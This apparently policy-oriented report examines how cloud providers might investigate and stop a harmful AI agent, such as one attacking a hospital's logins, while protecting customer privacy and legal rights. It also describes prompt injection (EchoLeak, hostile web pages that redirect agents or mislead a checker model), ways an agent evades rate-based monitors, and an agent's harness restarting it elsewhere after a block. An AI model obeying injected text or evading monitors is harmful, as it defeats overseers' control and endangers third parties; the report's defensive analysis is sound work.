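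Several complaints about the same machine are stronger evidence than one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from looking for patterns across many, and describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage. A provider can do a simple version of both. If four unrelated companies report the same address within an hour, they are less likely to all be mistaken or to have all forgotten ordering a test, though a security firm may test many clients in one night.

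### What incident investigators need

People who investigate AI incidents ask for far more information than a provider could or should collect. Ezell and colleagues want to establish why an agent caused harm, and they group the possible causes into flaws in the system, such as poor training data; circumstances, such as a hostile web page; and observable errors in how the agent handled its task, such as overlooking an instruction.

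To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including web pages the agent read and any written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues also want developers and deployers to record how the agent gained access to each tool, for instance with the user's password or through an account it created.

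In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen. But to determine why the assistant complied, outsiders would need the email, the prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. Public incident databases, which rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, don't contain such material.

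The host of a virtual machine wouldn't normally have most of this information, and doesn't need it to decide whether to block an attack. The host's records usefully overlap with what Ezell and colleagues call log metadata: times, anonymised user and session identifiers, location, and the version of the model or component. They say this metadata can help with all three kinds of cause. If the deployer keeps it in a form that matches the provider's records, the provider can leave the rest of the log with the deployer until an investigator asks for it.

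### A minimum record for the night case

The following record shows what the provider might know at 2:25 from the complaint, its own records and two phone calls.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Repeated login attempts at the hospital, none successful so far | The hospital, on a number the provider looked up itself |
| Address and time | Source address and port, first and last attempt in UTC | The hospital's server log |
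| Workload | The virtual machine that had this address at those times | The provider's network records |
| Traffic | Connections to the hospital, number of other companies contacted, time of the latest connection | The provider's connection records |
| Customer | The firm's name and emergency number, and the date that number last changed | Account records |
| Account changes | Unusual sign-ins, new keys and new administrators in the past week | Sign-in and management logs |
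| Authorisation | "Not confirmed", with the names of the people asked | The hospital's security department, and the firm's list of agreed targets if it filed one |
| Agent | Identifier or run number, here "unknown" | The complaint or the firm |
| Restart | Where the harness runs and who can stop it, here "unknown" | The firm |
| Response | Calls made, action taken, and whether the attempts stopped | The provider and the hospital |

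None of the fields requires the provider to read prompts, files or memory. The record gives the number of other companies contacted but not their names, because the names could reveal the firm's clients. The record is still sensitive enough to need limits on who may read it and for how long.

Even with two entries unknown, the record shows that this machine is still trying to log in at the hospital and that nobody has confirmed the hospital agreed to the attempts. That isn't enough for the provider to fairly conclude that the firm is attacking the hospital.

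**An authorised security test** would produce almost the same record. If the hospital's security department hired the firm without telling the night staff, the complaint would still be sincere, the address correct and the attempts real, and nobody might answer the firm's phone. Only the authorisation field could show that the firm had permission, and it may still be empty at 2:25, so the entry should be "not confirmed" rather than "unauthorised".

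The firm could avoid this by filing a list of targets, dates and contacts before the test. The provider would still have to find the hospital's security department independently, because a dishonest customer could list an accomplice's number. The list also needs exact addresses, so that the provider can tell when a test goes beyond what the hospital authorised. For example, the hospital might agree to a test of its public website, but the agent might move on to the system that holds patients' records. The provider would miss this if the hospital confirmed only that it had hired the firm.

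**A hijacked customer** is harder to recognise. Suppose an intruder steals the firm's cloud password and starts an agent on the firm's machine. The record correctly identifies the machine and the account, but the firm didn't start the agent. If the intruder also found the firm's signing key, the agent's identifier would point to the firm as well. An identity check wouldn't help, because the firm gave its real identity when it opened the account.

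Account changes are the best clues. A first sign-in from an unfamiliar country at 1:40, followed by a new access key, would suggest a hijacking, although an employee on a business trip could produce the same records. The provider also needs to know when the emergency number last changed, because an intruder may have replaced it. If it changed at 1:45, the provider should call the old number.

When the firm answers, it may report that its harness has no record of the commands. This fits a hijacking, but a guilty firm could give the same answer. The provider can block the connections to the hospital before it knows which is true, since an honest firm would also want the attempts stopped. Closing the firm's account as a punishment would be wrong until someone has examined the sign-ins.

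A third possibility is that the firm's own agent read a hostile web page and followed the instructions on it. From outside, a provider couldn't tell this from an order by the owner, because in both cases the sign-ins would be normal, the identifier would be valid and the harness would contain every command. The web page and the agent's instructions would show the difference, but both are in the part of the record that the firm holds.

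## Privacy: what inspection exposes and how to expose less

The provider could read the firm's record of the run to find out whether the owner or a hostile web page gave the order. Its staff would also see the names of the firm's clients, the weaknesses the agent had found in those clients' systems and anything else the owner had typed into the same session, and they would still know all of it if the firm was innocent.

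### What customers stand to lose

Chan and colleagues warn that if people hand a wide range of tasks to agents, information about the agents might amount to information about their users. Someone who looks for a divorce lawyer, a flat and a new bank account leaves traces with several businesses. If an agent does all three searches, a single log contains them all, often with the user's reasons, because the user had to explain the situation to get useful help. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to watch than people, since agents' activity passes through the company that deploys them.

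Business customers have trade secrets. Cloud companies have promised some of them that nobody will train AI on their data and that the data will stay in the customer's own part of the cloud. In the night case, the most sensitive item may be the result of the firm's work, a list of passwords that opened thirty companies' systems. Those companies can use the list to see which passwords to change, but a thief who gets it first can use it to break in.

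Monitoring can also do harm when nobody finds anything. A journalist who suspects that a cloud company reads her agent's instructions may decide not to research that company, or a government it does business with. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of requests that people never make. It probably varies a great deal between customers, and someone converting holiday videos may not care at all. Switching providers is only a partial remedy, since a few companies host so much that a monitoring practice they shared would affect much of society.

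Stored logs create a further risk because people other than the provider might read them. Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could take sensitive customer information from a compute provider with poor security. Governments can also demand this information.

Patients' privacy is also at stake, because the hospital's login page may lead to the medical records of people who never signed a contract with the provider. If the provider looks at nothing and the agent gets in, those patients could lose far more than the firm would have lost through an inspection. The best reason for restraint is still that routine inspection exposes every customer every night, when very few of them are attacking anyone.

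### How much metadata gives away

The firm's connection records contain no prompts or passwords, but they show every company the agent contacted. If the firm tests other companies' defences, those records reveal its clients. Similarly, if a small drug company's machine regularly contacts a patent office and a clinical trials registry, then one evening starts exchanging data with a law firm known for mergers, a competitor who saw the records might guess that a merger was being discussed. Encrypting the messages wouldn't hide which companies the agent contacted, and the traffic experiments showed that the messages' timing and size can sometimes reveal more.

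Metadata is also easier to search than content. One database query can list every customer who contacted a particular clinic, newspaper or trade union in the past year, whereas finding out what a million prompts are about requires a person or a language model to read them, and either will misread some. Searching a year of connection records can therefore be more intrusive than reading a single prompt, though most customers would object more strongly to having the prompt read.

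### What US law allows

A U.S. Senate report (1986) described a problem that would be familiar to cloud customers today. Companies that processed data for others often kept copies for about three months in case their systems failed. Because an outside company controlled the copies, the Constitution might not protect them at all. The report cited a case in which a bank customer had no standing to contest the disclosure of his records.

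Congress responded that year with the Stored Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). Besides messaging services, the act covers any "remote computing service", which the Code defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system. That definition appears to include companies that rent out virtual machines.

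The Act restricts disclosure much more than it restricts looking. It makes unauthorised access to stored messages a crime but exempts conduct that the service's provider authorises. A provider that opened the firm's files might break its contract or another law, but probably not this provision. The rules for passing information on depend on what it is:

- **Content.** The provider may not knowingly disclose it to anyone unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the customer's consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and an emergency in which the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it to tell the government without delay.
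- **Other customer records**, such as names and connection times. The provider may give these to any private party, but it needs an exception or a legal order to give them to the government.

According to FindLaw, the disclosure rules had the same wording in January 2024.

In the night case, the rule for other records could oddly depend on who runs the hospital. This Act would let the provider tell a private hospital which customer had the address. A county-run hospital might count as a governmental entity, and the provider would then need an exception. An attack on equipment that keeps patients alive might qualify as an emergency, but a few wrong passwords probably wouldn't. The provider can avoid the question by phoning the firm directly and not naming it to the hospital.

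Another exception lets a provider give the police content that seems to concern a crime, but only if the provider obtained it inadvertently. A provider could hardly claim that if its employee had opened the firm's files to look for evidence.

The Act's ban on disclosing a remote computing customer's content applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access that content for services other than storage and processing. A customer who lets the provider read its files for an additional service, such as extra monitoring, might therefore weaken its protection, depending on how a court interprets "processing".

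The government can also compel disclosure. It needs a warrant for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. Under the statute's wording, the government can get content from a remote computing service with a warrant, or with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer, and it can sometimes delay the notice. Constitutional case law may require more. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* makes providers preserve and disclose content and other records as the Act requires. But a provider cannot hand over a log that it never made or has already deleted, so some customers will prefer a provider that keeps little data.

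The Wiretap Act governs communications in transit. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), generally forbids intercepting them. Under the provider exception, a communication service's employees may intercept communications in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. An archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, likewise refers to the rights or property of the communication's "carrier".

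The hospital's login page doesn't belong to the provider, but the provider could argue that attacks from its network harm its own business, for instance because other companies start blocking its addresses. That argument is reasonable for examining one machine after a complaint but dangerous as a justification for reading everybody's traffic, because almost any misconduct by a customer could hurt the provider's reputation. The exception forbids random monitoring except for quality checks, but this limit applies only to providers of "wire" communication, which in this law means roughly voice calls, so it doesn't clearly protect an agent's data traffic.

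The Act is clearer about connection records. It lets a provider of an electronic communication service record that a communication started or finished in order to protect itself, its users or other providers from unlawful or abusive use of the service. These records contain much of what a provider needs to check a complaint.

Consent can also make an interception lawful. Federal law generally requires it from only one party to a communication, as long as the interception has no criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose, though some states are stricter. The firm could consent in its contract. The hospital could also consent, since the login attempts are addressed to it. Its consent would cover only the agent's messages to the hospital, which is about all the provider needs.

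### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. An agent's log may well contain such data. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to files that contain people's details. The GDPR doesn't protect trade secrets as such.

The Carter Center's *General Data Protection Regulation* entry quotes the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that an organisation must specify its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use it for incompatible ones. A provider that collects connection records for billing therefore shouldn't assume that it may search them for harmful agents. It should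 name security as a purpose from the start and work out which records that purpose requires. It could easily justify keeping a record of which customer had which address, but would have more trouble justifying a copy of every prompt.

The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A cloud company is usually a processor for the personal data in its customers' files and a controller for its own account records. Article 29 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows a processor to use the data only on the controller's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A provider that opened the firm's files to investigate the firm would therefore have to show that the firm's instructions covered this or that the law required it.

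Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, quoted in the abstract of *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* (2025), bars governments from placing online intermediaries under any general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The law's introductory part, as published by the Council of the European Union, gives cloud computing as an example of a hosting service, so many compute providers should be covered. A law that required every cloud company to search all its customers for harmful agents would probably conflict with Article 8, though an order about one particular machine might not.

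Providers may still choose to inspect. Under the Council of the European Union's text, they don't lose their protection from liability for customers' illegal content merely because they carry out voluntary checks, provided that they act diligently and in good faith. That includes taking reasonable measures to make their automated tools reliable enough to minimize errors. Simple rules that mistake ordinary software for agents would be hard to defend under that standard.

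A sufficiently detailed and well-supported complaint can give a provider actual knowledge of illegal content, which general awareness that some customers break the law does not. This gives the provider a legal reason to take such complaints seriously without monitoring every customer in advance.

The table shows how these rules apply to the kinds of information a provider could observe. Article 8 is relevant to all of them except perhaps the provider's own account records and hardware readings, which customers neither send nor store.

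| Information | US statutes | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, requests for resources | Disclosure to private parties allowed, to government only under an exception or order | Applies if they identify a person |
| Network metadata | The same disclosure rules, and recording connections to prevent abuse is allowed | Applies if it identifies a person |
| Hardware readings | Probably the same disclosure rules, once linked to a customer | Seldom applies |
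| Content in transit | No interception without an exception, such as consent | Personal data normally only on the customer's instructions |
| Memory, files, stored prompts | The provider's own access largely unrestricted by these two Acts, disclosure of stored content restricted | Personal data normally only on the customer's instructions |

US law is therefore weakest on access by the provider itself, and customers have to rely mainly on their contracts and on technical barriers.

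### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

The simplest way for a provider to protect information is not to collect it. The provider can decide in advance to record only the few facts it needs to check a complaint.

A provider can also record only a sample of its traffic. Networks divide traffic into small packets, and the provider might record one in a thousand. If the agent sends four packets to each of 5,000 servers, about 20 of those 20,000 packets will be in the sample, enough to suggest that one machine is contacting many unfamiliar servers. But if the agent sent the hospital only 100 packets, the chance that the sample includes any of them is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. Sampling can therefore reveal a large sweep while hiding most individual contacts, but it would usually leave the provider unable to confirm a particular victim's complaint.

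Deleting logs early limits how much a thief or a court order can reach, without making the logs less detailed while they exist. Even a service sold as keeping no logs may keep them briefly. Chan and colleagues report that Google's version kept them for 72 hours. If a hospital noticed a Saturday-morning attack on Monday, the logs would still exist, but a week later they would be gone. Chan and colleagues also warn that some harms appear only after an agent has finished, so investigators may need its logs long afterwards.

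A sensible compromise is for the provider to delete connection records after a few days or weeks. If someone complains about a machine, the provider keeps that machine's records until the complaint is settled and deletes the rest on schedule. To choose the period, the provider needs figures on how long victims usually take to complain. It also has to delete its backup copies, since early deletion doesn't protect privacy while copies remain.

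### Automated checks that keep no logs

A monitoring program can examine traffic without storing it. For example, it might count how many unfamiliar servers each machine has contacted on login ports in the past ten minutes. If the count passes 200, the program alerts the staff. Otherwise it overwrites the count, leaving no record of the traffic.

An automated program that applies a narrow rule, such as counting connections, largely protects privacy because no person sees the data. But the customer has to trust the provider about the rule. By changing a line or two, the provider could make the same program flag everyone who visits an opposition party's website, and customers wouldn't notice. An outside auditor who inspects the rules and any changes to them would be a better safeguard than a promise that the program keeps no logs.

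Such a check also misses an attacker who works slowly. An agent that contacts 199 servers every ten minutes never sets off the alarm, although it reaches more than 28,000 in a day. Dividing the work among many machines also evades the check. Chan and colleagues observe that some harmful behaviour shows up only when a monitor combines information about several agents, which requires storing some information about each of them.

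Chan and colleagues suggest that users could ask a person to review any action that impedes their agent. If the program has kept only the alarm, the reviewer has no evidence for judging whether the action was a mistake. The program could instead save the few minutes of connection records that set off each alarm and delete them after the time for a challenge has passed. It would still keep no log of customers who never cause an alarm.

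### Limiting who can open the records

A provider that must keep records can limit how much each person sees. Chan and colleagues distinguish between the granularity and the quantity of access. Granularity is the level of detail: someone might see only totals, individual records without names, or records that identify people. Quantity is the number of records someone can see, which might be all of them, those that match an approved search, or particular records requested for a compelling reason. They recommend giving people only as much of each as a legitimate purpose requires.

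In the night case, access could widen as the evidence grew:

1. Before the hospital calls, the night staff see only how many machines have passed the alarm limit.
2. With a complaint in hand, they may search for one address and time. They see the machine's number and its connections to the hospital, but no customer name.
3. If the records match the complaint, a second employee can release the firm's name and emergency number.
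4. Nobody at the provider can open the firm's prompts or files on this evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve access to identifiable information in an investigation.

Removing names gives less protection than it seems to. Anyone who knows two or three of the firm's clients could recognise it from the list of companies its machine contacts, which is why the staff in this example see only the connections to the hospital. Requiring a second employee's approval also has weaknesses. If she approves every request within seconds, her approval adds little protection, and if she can't be reached at 2:25, the attack continues. The full records still exist, so an intruder with an administrator's password, or a government with a valid order, could get them without following the provider's steps.

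Alternatively, a third party could hold the detailed log. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts and decentralised custody, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. The firm's harness could encrypt its log as it runs, send it to an independent custodian and send the provider only a digital fingerprint of each minute's entries. The firm, the custodian and an adjudicator would each hold part of the key, and any two of them could open the log together. The custodian then couldn't read the log alone, but after a serious complaint it and the adjudicator could open it even if the firm objected.

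Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check that their logs can reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome and distinguish them from a person's. Such a log would help the adjudicator decide whether the owner had ordered the break-in or a web page had misled the agent.

The fingerprints would prove only that nobody had altered the log afterwards, so a dishonest firm could still write false entries from the start. The provider's connection records offer a partial check, because they would show that a log omitting 48 connections to the hospital is incomplete. An invented instruction from a client would be much harder to expose. This arrangement suits the investigation that follows a temporary block, but it is too slow for the first response because the adjudicator is probably also asleep at 2:25.

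### Matching a victim's evidence without sharing lists

A victim and a provider may each have part of the evidence and good reasons not to show it to the other. In the basic night case they don't need a special method, because the hospital can report the source address. But if the agent had sent its login attempts through relays at other companies, the hospital's log would contain the relays' addresses instead of the provider's.

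Suppose the hospital has also collected 40 suspicious addresses. It doesn't want to circulate the list, because that could warn the attacker and some of the addresses may belong to innocent people. The provider has a list of two million outside addresses that its customers contacted between 1:30 and 2:30, and it doesn't want to reveal its list either.

If two providers compared their lists of internet addresses by exchanging hashes, each could still recover the other's IPv4 addresses. A hash function turns each address into a fixed code that nobody can directly reverse. But IPv4, the older and still common form of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so either provider could compute the code for every one and match the results against the other's list.

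*Private set intersection* solves this by adding a secret number on each side. One version works as follows:

1. The hospital and the provider agree on a function $H$ that turns an address into an element of a mathematical group. In this group, raising an element to a power is easy, but finding out which power someone used isn't practical. The hospital chooses a secret number $a$, and the provider chooses a secret number $b$.
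2. For each suspicious address $x$, the hospital sends $H(x)^a$, in random order. The provider can't read these values. It raises each to the power $b$, which gives $H(x)^{ab}$.
3. For each address $y$ on its own list, the provider sends $H(y)^b$. The hospital raises each to the power $a$ and returns the results in the same order.
4. The provider compares the two sets of results. Since $(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a$, a value appears in both sets when both lists contain the same address. The provider knows the order of its own list, so it can tell which of its entries matched.

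The provider learns which addresses are on both lists. The hospital learns only how long the provider's list is. An ordinary server can do the calculations for two million addresses in minutes.

Three addresses might match. Two belong to a large web host that 9,000 of the provider's customers contacted that hour, so those matches are almost no evidence about any one customer. The third is an obscure relay that only the firm's machine contacted, 48 times, at moments that correspond to the attempts in the hospital's log. The provider would still need the hospital to confirm those times. It would then have good grounds to call the firm, but would have learned nothing about whether the hospital had ordered a test.

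Either party could cheat. The provider could add guesses to its list to discover which addresses the hospital suspects, so the hospital should limit the list's length. Someone posing as a victim could submit the addresses of a rival's business partners as "suspicious" to get the provider to cut off the rival's machine. The method keeps the lists secret but doesn't check that they are accurate. It also finds only exact matches, so it misses an agent that moves to a new relay.

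Few hospitals could set this up in the middle of the night. The method works better for attacks that last for days, with staff on both sides who have prepared for it. In July 2026, a routine comparison might have connected Hugging Face's intruder with OpenAI's agents sooner, but OpenAI would first have had to find the relevant traces in its enormous logs, and someone would have had to think of comparing the two companies.

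### A checker inside protected hardware

Addresses are easy to match, but a program or person has to read the log to determine whether the agent was following its owner's instructions. With confidential computing, a program could do this in memory that neither the provider nor the hospital can read.

The firm, the provider and perhaps the hospital would first inspect the checking program and agree on the questions it would answer. The program would start inside the protected hardware and prove by remote attestation that nobody had changed it. The firm would then send it the encrypted log. The program might answer a single question, such as whether the owner had instructed the agent to contact this hospital, and then erase the log.

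Each answer reveals some information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among $2^{20}$ (about a million) possibilities, so a provider free to ask anything might gradually extract the firm's client list. The parties therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

This method can fail even if the hardware is sound:

- The firm may supply a false or incomplete log. Attestation covers the checker, but not the truth of what it reads.
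- A checker that understands ordinary language probably has to be a language model. A hostile web page, saved in the log, could contain instructions meant to mislead the checker as well as the agent.
- If the answer is wrong, the provider's staff can't examine the text to find out why. Someone with the customer's permission would have to repeat the check by hand.

The hardware may also have flaws that let a skilled attacker with access to the machine recover secrets. A customer may accept that risk for a yes-or-no question about one log. Running every customer's prompts through such a checker every night would be harder to accept, because customers would then be trusting one piece of hardware and one program with all their content.

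### Statistics that identify nobody

A regulator or researcher may want to know how common login attacks from rented machines are, but not who carries them out. The provider can publish totals, but even these can reveal a customer's identity. If the count for a small town falls from one to zero on the day a local firm closes its account, anyone who knows about the closure can guess whose machine it was.

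*Differential privacy*, which Chan and colleagues mention for summary statistics, adds a small random error to each total. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ only in one customer's data. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular customer's data was included.

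Suppose 212 customers' machines passed the alarm limit last night, and the provider uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$. It could add or subtract a random amount, about two on average, and publish a figure such as 210 or 215. Including or removing the firm's data would change the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A regulator could still see whether such attacks were increasing.

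The protection weakens with repetition. If the provider publishes a new figure on each of 30 nights, and the firm's machine could affect all of them, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up to 15 in the worst case. The guaranteed limit on the factor is then about 3.3 million, which is too high to be useful. The provider has to publish less often or add larger errors.

Statistics like these are designed to hide individual customers, so they can't help with the machine that is attacking the hospital. They can help the provider set the alarm limit and help outsiders judge how serious the problem is.

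### What Microsoft learned from its own records

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after a review that it said did not involve reading the customer's content. The review is a real-world test of how much a provider can establish from its own records, although it concerned a government's use of cloud storage and AI services, not a suspected AI agent.

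The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in early August that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The agency allegedly used it to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit that use.

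In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. It had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It found evidence there supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions and continued its review.

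Microsoft's records could support an existing allegation, but it is much less likely that they could have produced it. A large amount of storage in the Netherlands could hold intercepted phone calls, backups or satellite pictures. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers. The press supplied the explanation, and Microsoft could check whether its records fitted it. In the night case, the explanation comes from the hospital's complaint.

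Microsoft also had many more records to examine than most providers would. A large government customer generates contracts, invoices and years of correspondence with the provider's staff, some of which may mention what the customer is doing. The software firm rents one small machine, perhaps through a web form, and may never have emailed anyone at the provider. Its account would probably show little besides a monthly payment.

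The account comes from Microsoft, and outsiders can't easily confirm that its investigators never opened a file. Smith also didn't say in his statement which parts of the reporting the evidence supported. The case is still a useful precedent because a provider with a strong public reason to look at content said it had reached a decision without doing so.

The review took 41 days from its announcement to the decision. That may be reasonable for a dispute over long-term storage, but an agent guessing passwords could finish in an hour. Even in this case, the review may have been too slow. The unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The Guardian's intelligence sources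 said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

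## Mistaken shutdowns and measures short of termination

A provider that has minutes to decide, instead of Microsoft's 41 days, will sometimes stop the wrong agent. A *mistaken shutdown* means stopping an agent over a harm it was not causing, such as by cutting off the customer with the holiday videos. If an intruder is running an agent on the software firm's machine, cutting off that machine is not a mistaken shutdown, even though the firm is innocent, because the login attempts at the hospital come from that machine.

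A provider can't avoid mistaken shutdowns altogether, but it can choose measures that do little damage when it is wrong. How careful it has to be depends first on how rare harmful agents are.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider hosts 1,000,000 agent workloads one night and that 100 of them are doing harm. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful workloads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which sounds accurate. That gives 90 correct alarms. But 1% of the 999,900 harmless workloads is 9,999, so the share of alarms that are right is

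$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%.$$

Catching more of the harmful agents would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than one harmless workload in about 11,000. The chip-reading classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested wrongly flagged about one in 33.

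Real figures are scarce, and the few that exist suggest that the invented ones overstate how often an alarm would be right. One AI lab disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article from the security site BleepingComputer. At that rate, about one in 23,500, the same detector would be right about once in 260 alarms. The rate among a cloud company's customers could be higher, though, because those customers include criminals and the lab could count only the incidents it noticed.

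The 90% catch rate may also be an overestimate. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 of them every time.

A victim's complaint improves the odds enormously, because harmless agents seldom provoke one. The odds that a workload picked at random is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 90 times likelier for a harmful workload than for a harmless one (90% against 1%). If a complaint is 1,000 times likelier, the odds after both are

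$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 90\times 1{,}000\approx \frac{9}{1},$$

or a probability of about 90%. A complaint without any alarm would give only about 9%.

The 90% is right only if the complaint is genuine and independent of the alarm. A competitor could invent a complaint. Authorised security tests are a more ordinary problem, since the same sweep of login pages sets off the detector and worries the hospital's night staff. Suppose that 100 of the harmless workloads are such tests and that the detector flags 90 of them. Suppose also that people complain about one in five harmful agents, one in 20 tests and one in 5,000 of the other harmless workloads. The flagged workloads would then draw 18 complaints about harmful agents, between four and five about tests and two about the rest. The probability that a flagged workload with a complaint is harmful drops to about 74%. A call to the hospital's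 security department would remove most of that doubt, whereas improving the detector would not.

Companies now sell tools for stopping AI agents. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can stop an agent running inside a customer's organisation, keep it from restarting and cut its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that having a way to stop an agent is different from knowing when to use it.

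### How sure a provider needs to be

The answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is doing harm, $C$ the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one, and $L$ the harm that a stop averts if the agent is harmful. On average, leaving the agent alone costs $pL$ and stopping it costs $(1-p)C$. Stopping is better when

$$pL>(1-p)C,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

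Again with invented numbers, let $L$ be 100. If termination would cost an innocent customer 50, the provider should be at least 33% sure before terminating. If a brief pause would cost 0.5, it needs to be only 0.5% sure before pausing. An alarm alone makes the provider 0.9% sure, which is enough to pause the workload but not to terminate it. An alarm and a complaint together make it sure enough to do either.

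The main argument for reversible measures is that they need less evidence, so the provider can use them sooner and with less intrusion on the customer's privacy. But a provider that applied the same rule mechanically would pause every flagged workload, including 9,999 harmless ones. The totals appear to justify this, because the pauses would avert 9,000 units of harm and cause innocent customers about 5,000 units of harm.

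That result depends heavily on guesses. $L$ is the harm that the measure averts, and a brief pause may avert only half of the agent's harm if the agent carries on afterwards. With $L$ at 50, the threshold for a pause rises to just under 1%, and the alarm alone is no longer enough to justify one. Nobody can estimate these values precisely enough to decide on 10,000 pauses based on that difference.

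The average loss can also be small when a few customers lose a great deal. Suppose that 9,989 of the wrongly paused customers lose 0.1 each and the other ten, perhaps including one that runs an ambulance service's dispatch software, lose 400 each. The average is still 0.5, yet each of the ten loses four times as much as stopping a harmful agent would save. Those who benefit from the pauses mostly have no connection to the customers who bear the losses. A provider should therefore estimate $C$ for the particular customer it might pause, and it can ask customers in advance which machines it must never pause without calling first.

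If a detector wrongly pauses 1% of harmless workloads each night and its errors fall at random, a harmless workload that runs every night has a 26% chance of being paused at least once in a month. More likely, the errors aren't random, and the provider repeatedly pauses the same few customers because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

The rule also compares stopping the agent only with doing nothing, although the provider could spend ten minutes finding out more. If a harmful agent does one unit of harm a minute, a ten-minute check after an alarm alone allows about 0.09 units of expected harm, while pausing at once causes about 0.5, so the provider should check first. After an alarm and a complaint, the same check allows 9 units of expected harm, while a pause causes 0.05, so the provider should pause the agent first and check while it is stopped.

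For the same reason, termination has to beat suspension as well as inaction. If a suspension until morning averts 95 of the 100 units and costs an innocent customer 5, then termination averts only 5 units more and costs an innocent customer 45 more. The threshold for choosing it is

$$\frac{45}{45+5}=90\%,$$

instead of 33%. The alarm and the complaint only just reach that figure, and they fall well short once the provider allows for authorised tests. A provider that can suspend a machine will rarely have good reason to destroy it in the middle of the night.

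### Six measures, from a phone call to termination

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also lists graduated measures: throttling a system, restricting one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It also mentions the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill addresses the companies that make AI models, and the steps for a compute provider are somewhat different.

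| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks if the customer is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting the customer | Nothing until someone responds | Somebody's sleep |
| Slowing | Harm that needs volume, such as trying long lists of passwords | Jobs that must finish on time |
| Blocking outgoing traffic | New attacks on outsiders from this machine | Uploads, updates and services that rely on the connection |
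| Revoking credentials | Further use of the accounts that the credentials open | Every other program that uses the same credentials |
| Suspension with state saved | Everything on the machine | Open connections, deadlines and dependent services |
| Termination | Everything on the machine, permanently | The same things, plus unsaved work |

**Contacting the customer** is a small enough step that a provider could take it on weak evidence, but customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings if the provider sent 10,000 automatic ones a night. Copying the machine's disk before contacting the customer would preserve evidence that a guilty customer might delete, but it would also create a second copy of everything private on the disk.

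**Slowing** works only if the provider limits something the harmful activity depends on. The agent in the night case uses little computing, so cutting the machine's processor time would barely affect it, while the customer converting videos would still be waiting at noon. Limiting the number of new servers the machine may contact each minute would barely affect the video job, but an agent with thousands of addresses to try would take days instead of hours. This limit wouldn't stop an agent that already has a working password, because it needs only one connection.

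**Blocking outgoing traffic** can be very narrow. If the provider blocks only traffic to the hospital's addresses, an innocent firm loses almost nothing, but a harmful agent moves on to the next company on its list. Blocking all outgoing traffic also protects the other companies on the list. If the machine has to fetch its instructions from outside, a full block may also cut the agent off from its harness, which may then start a replacement at another provider.

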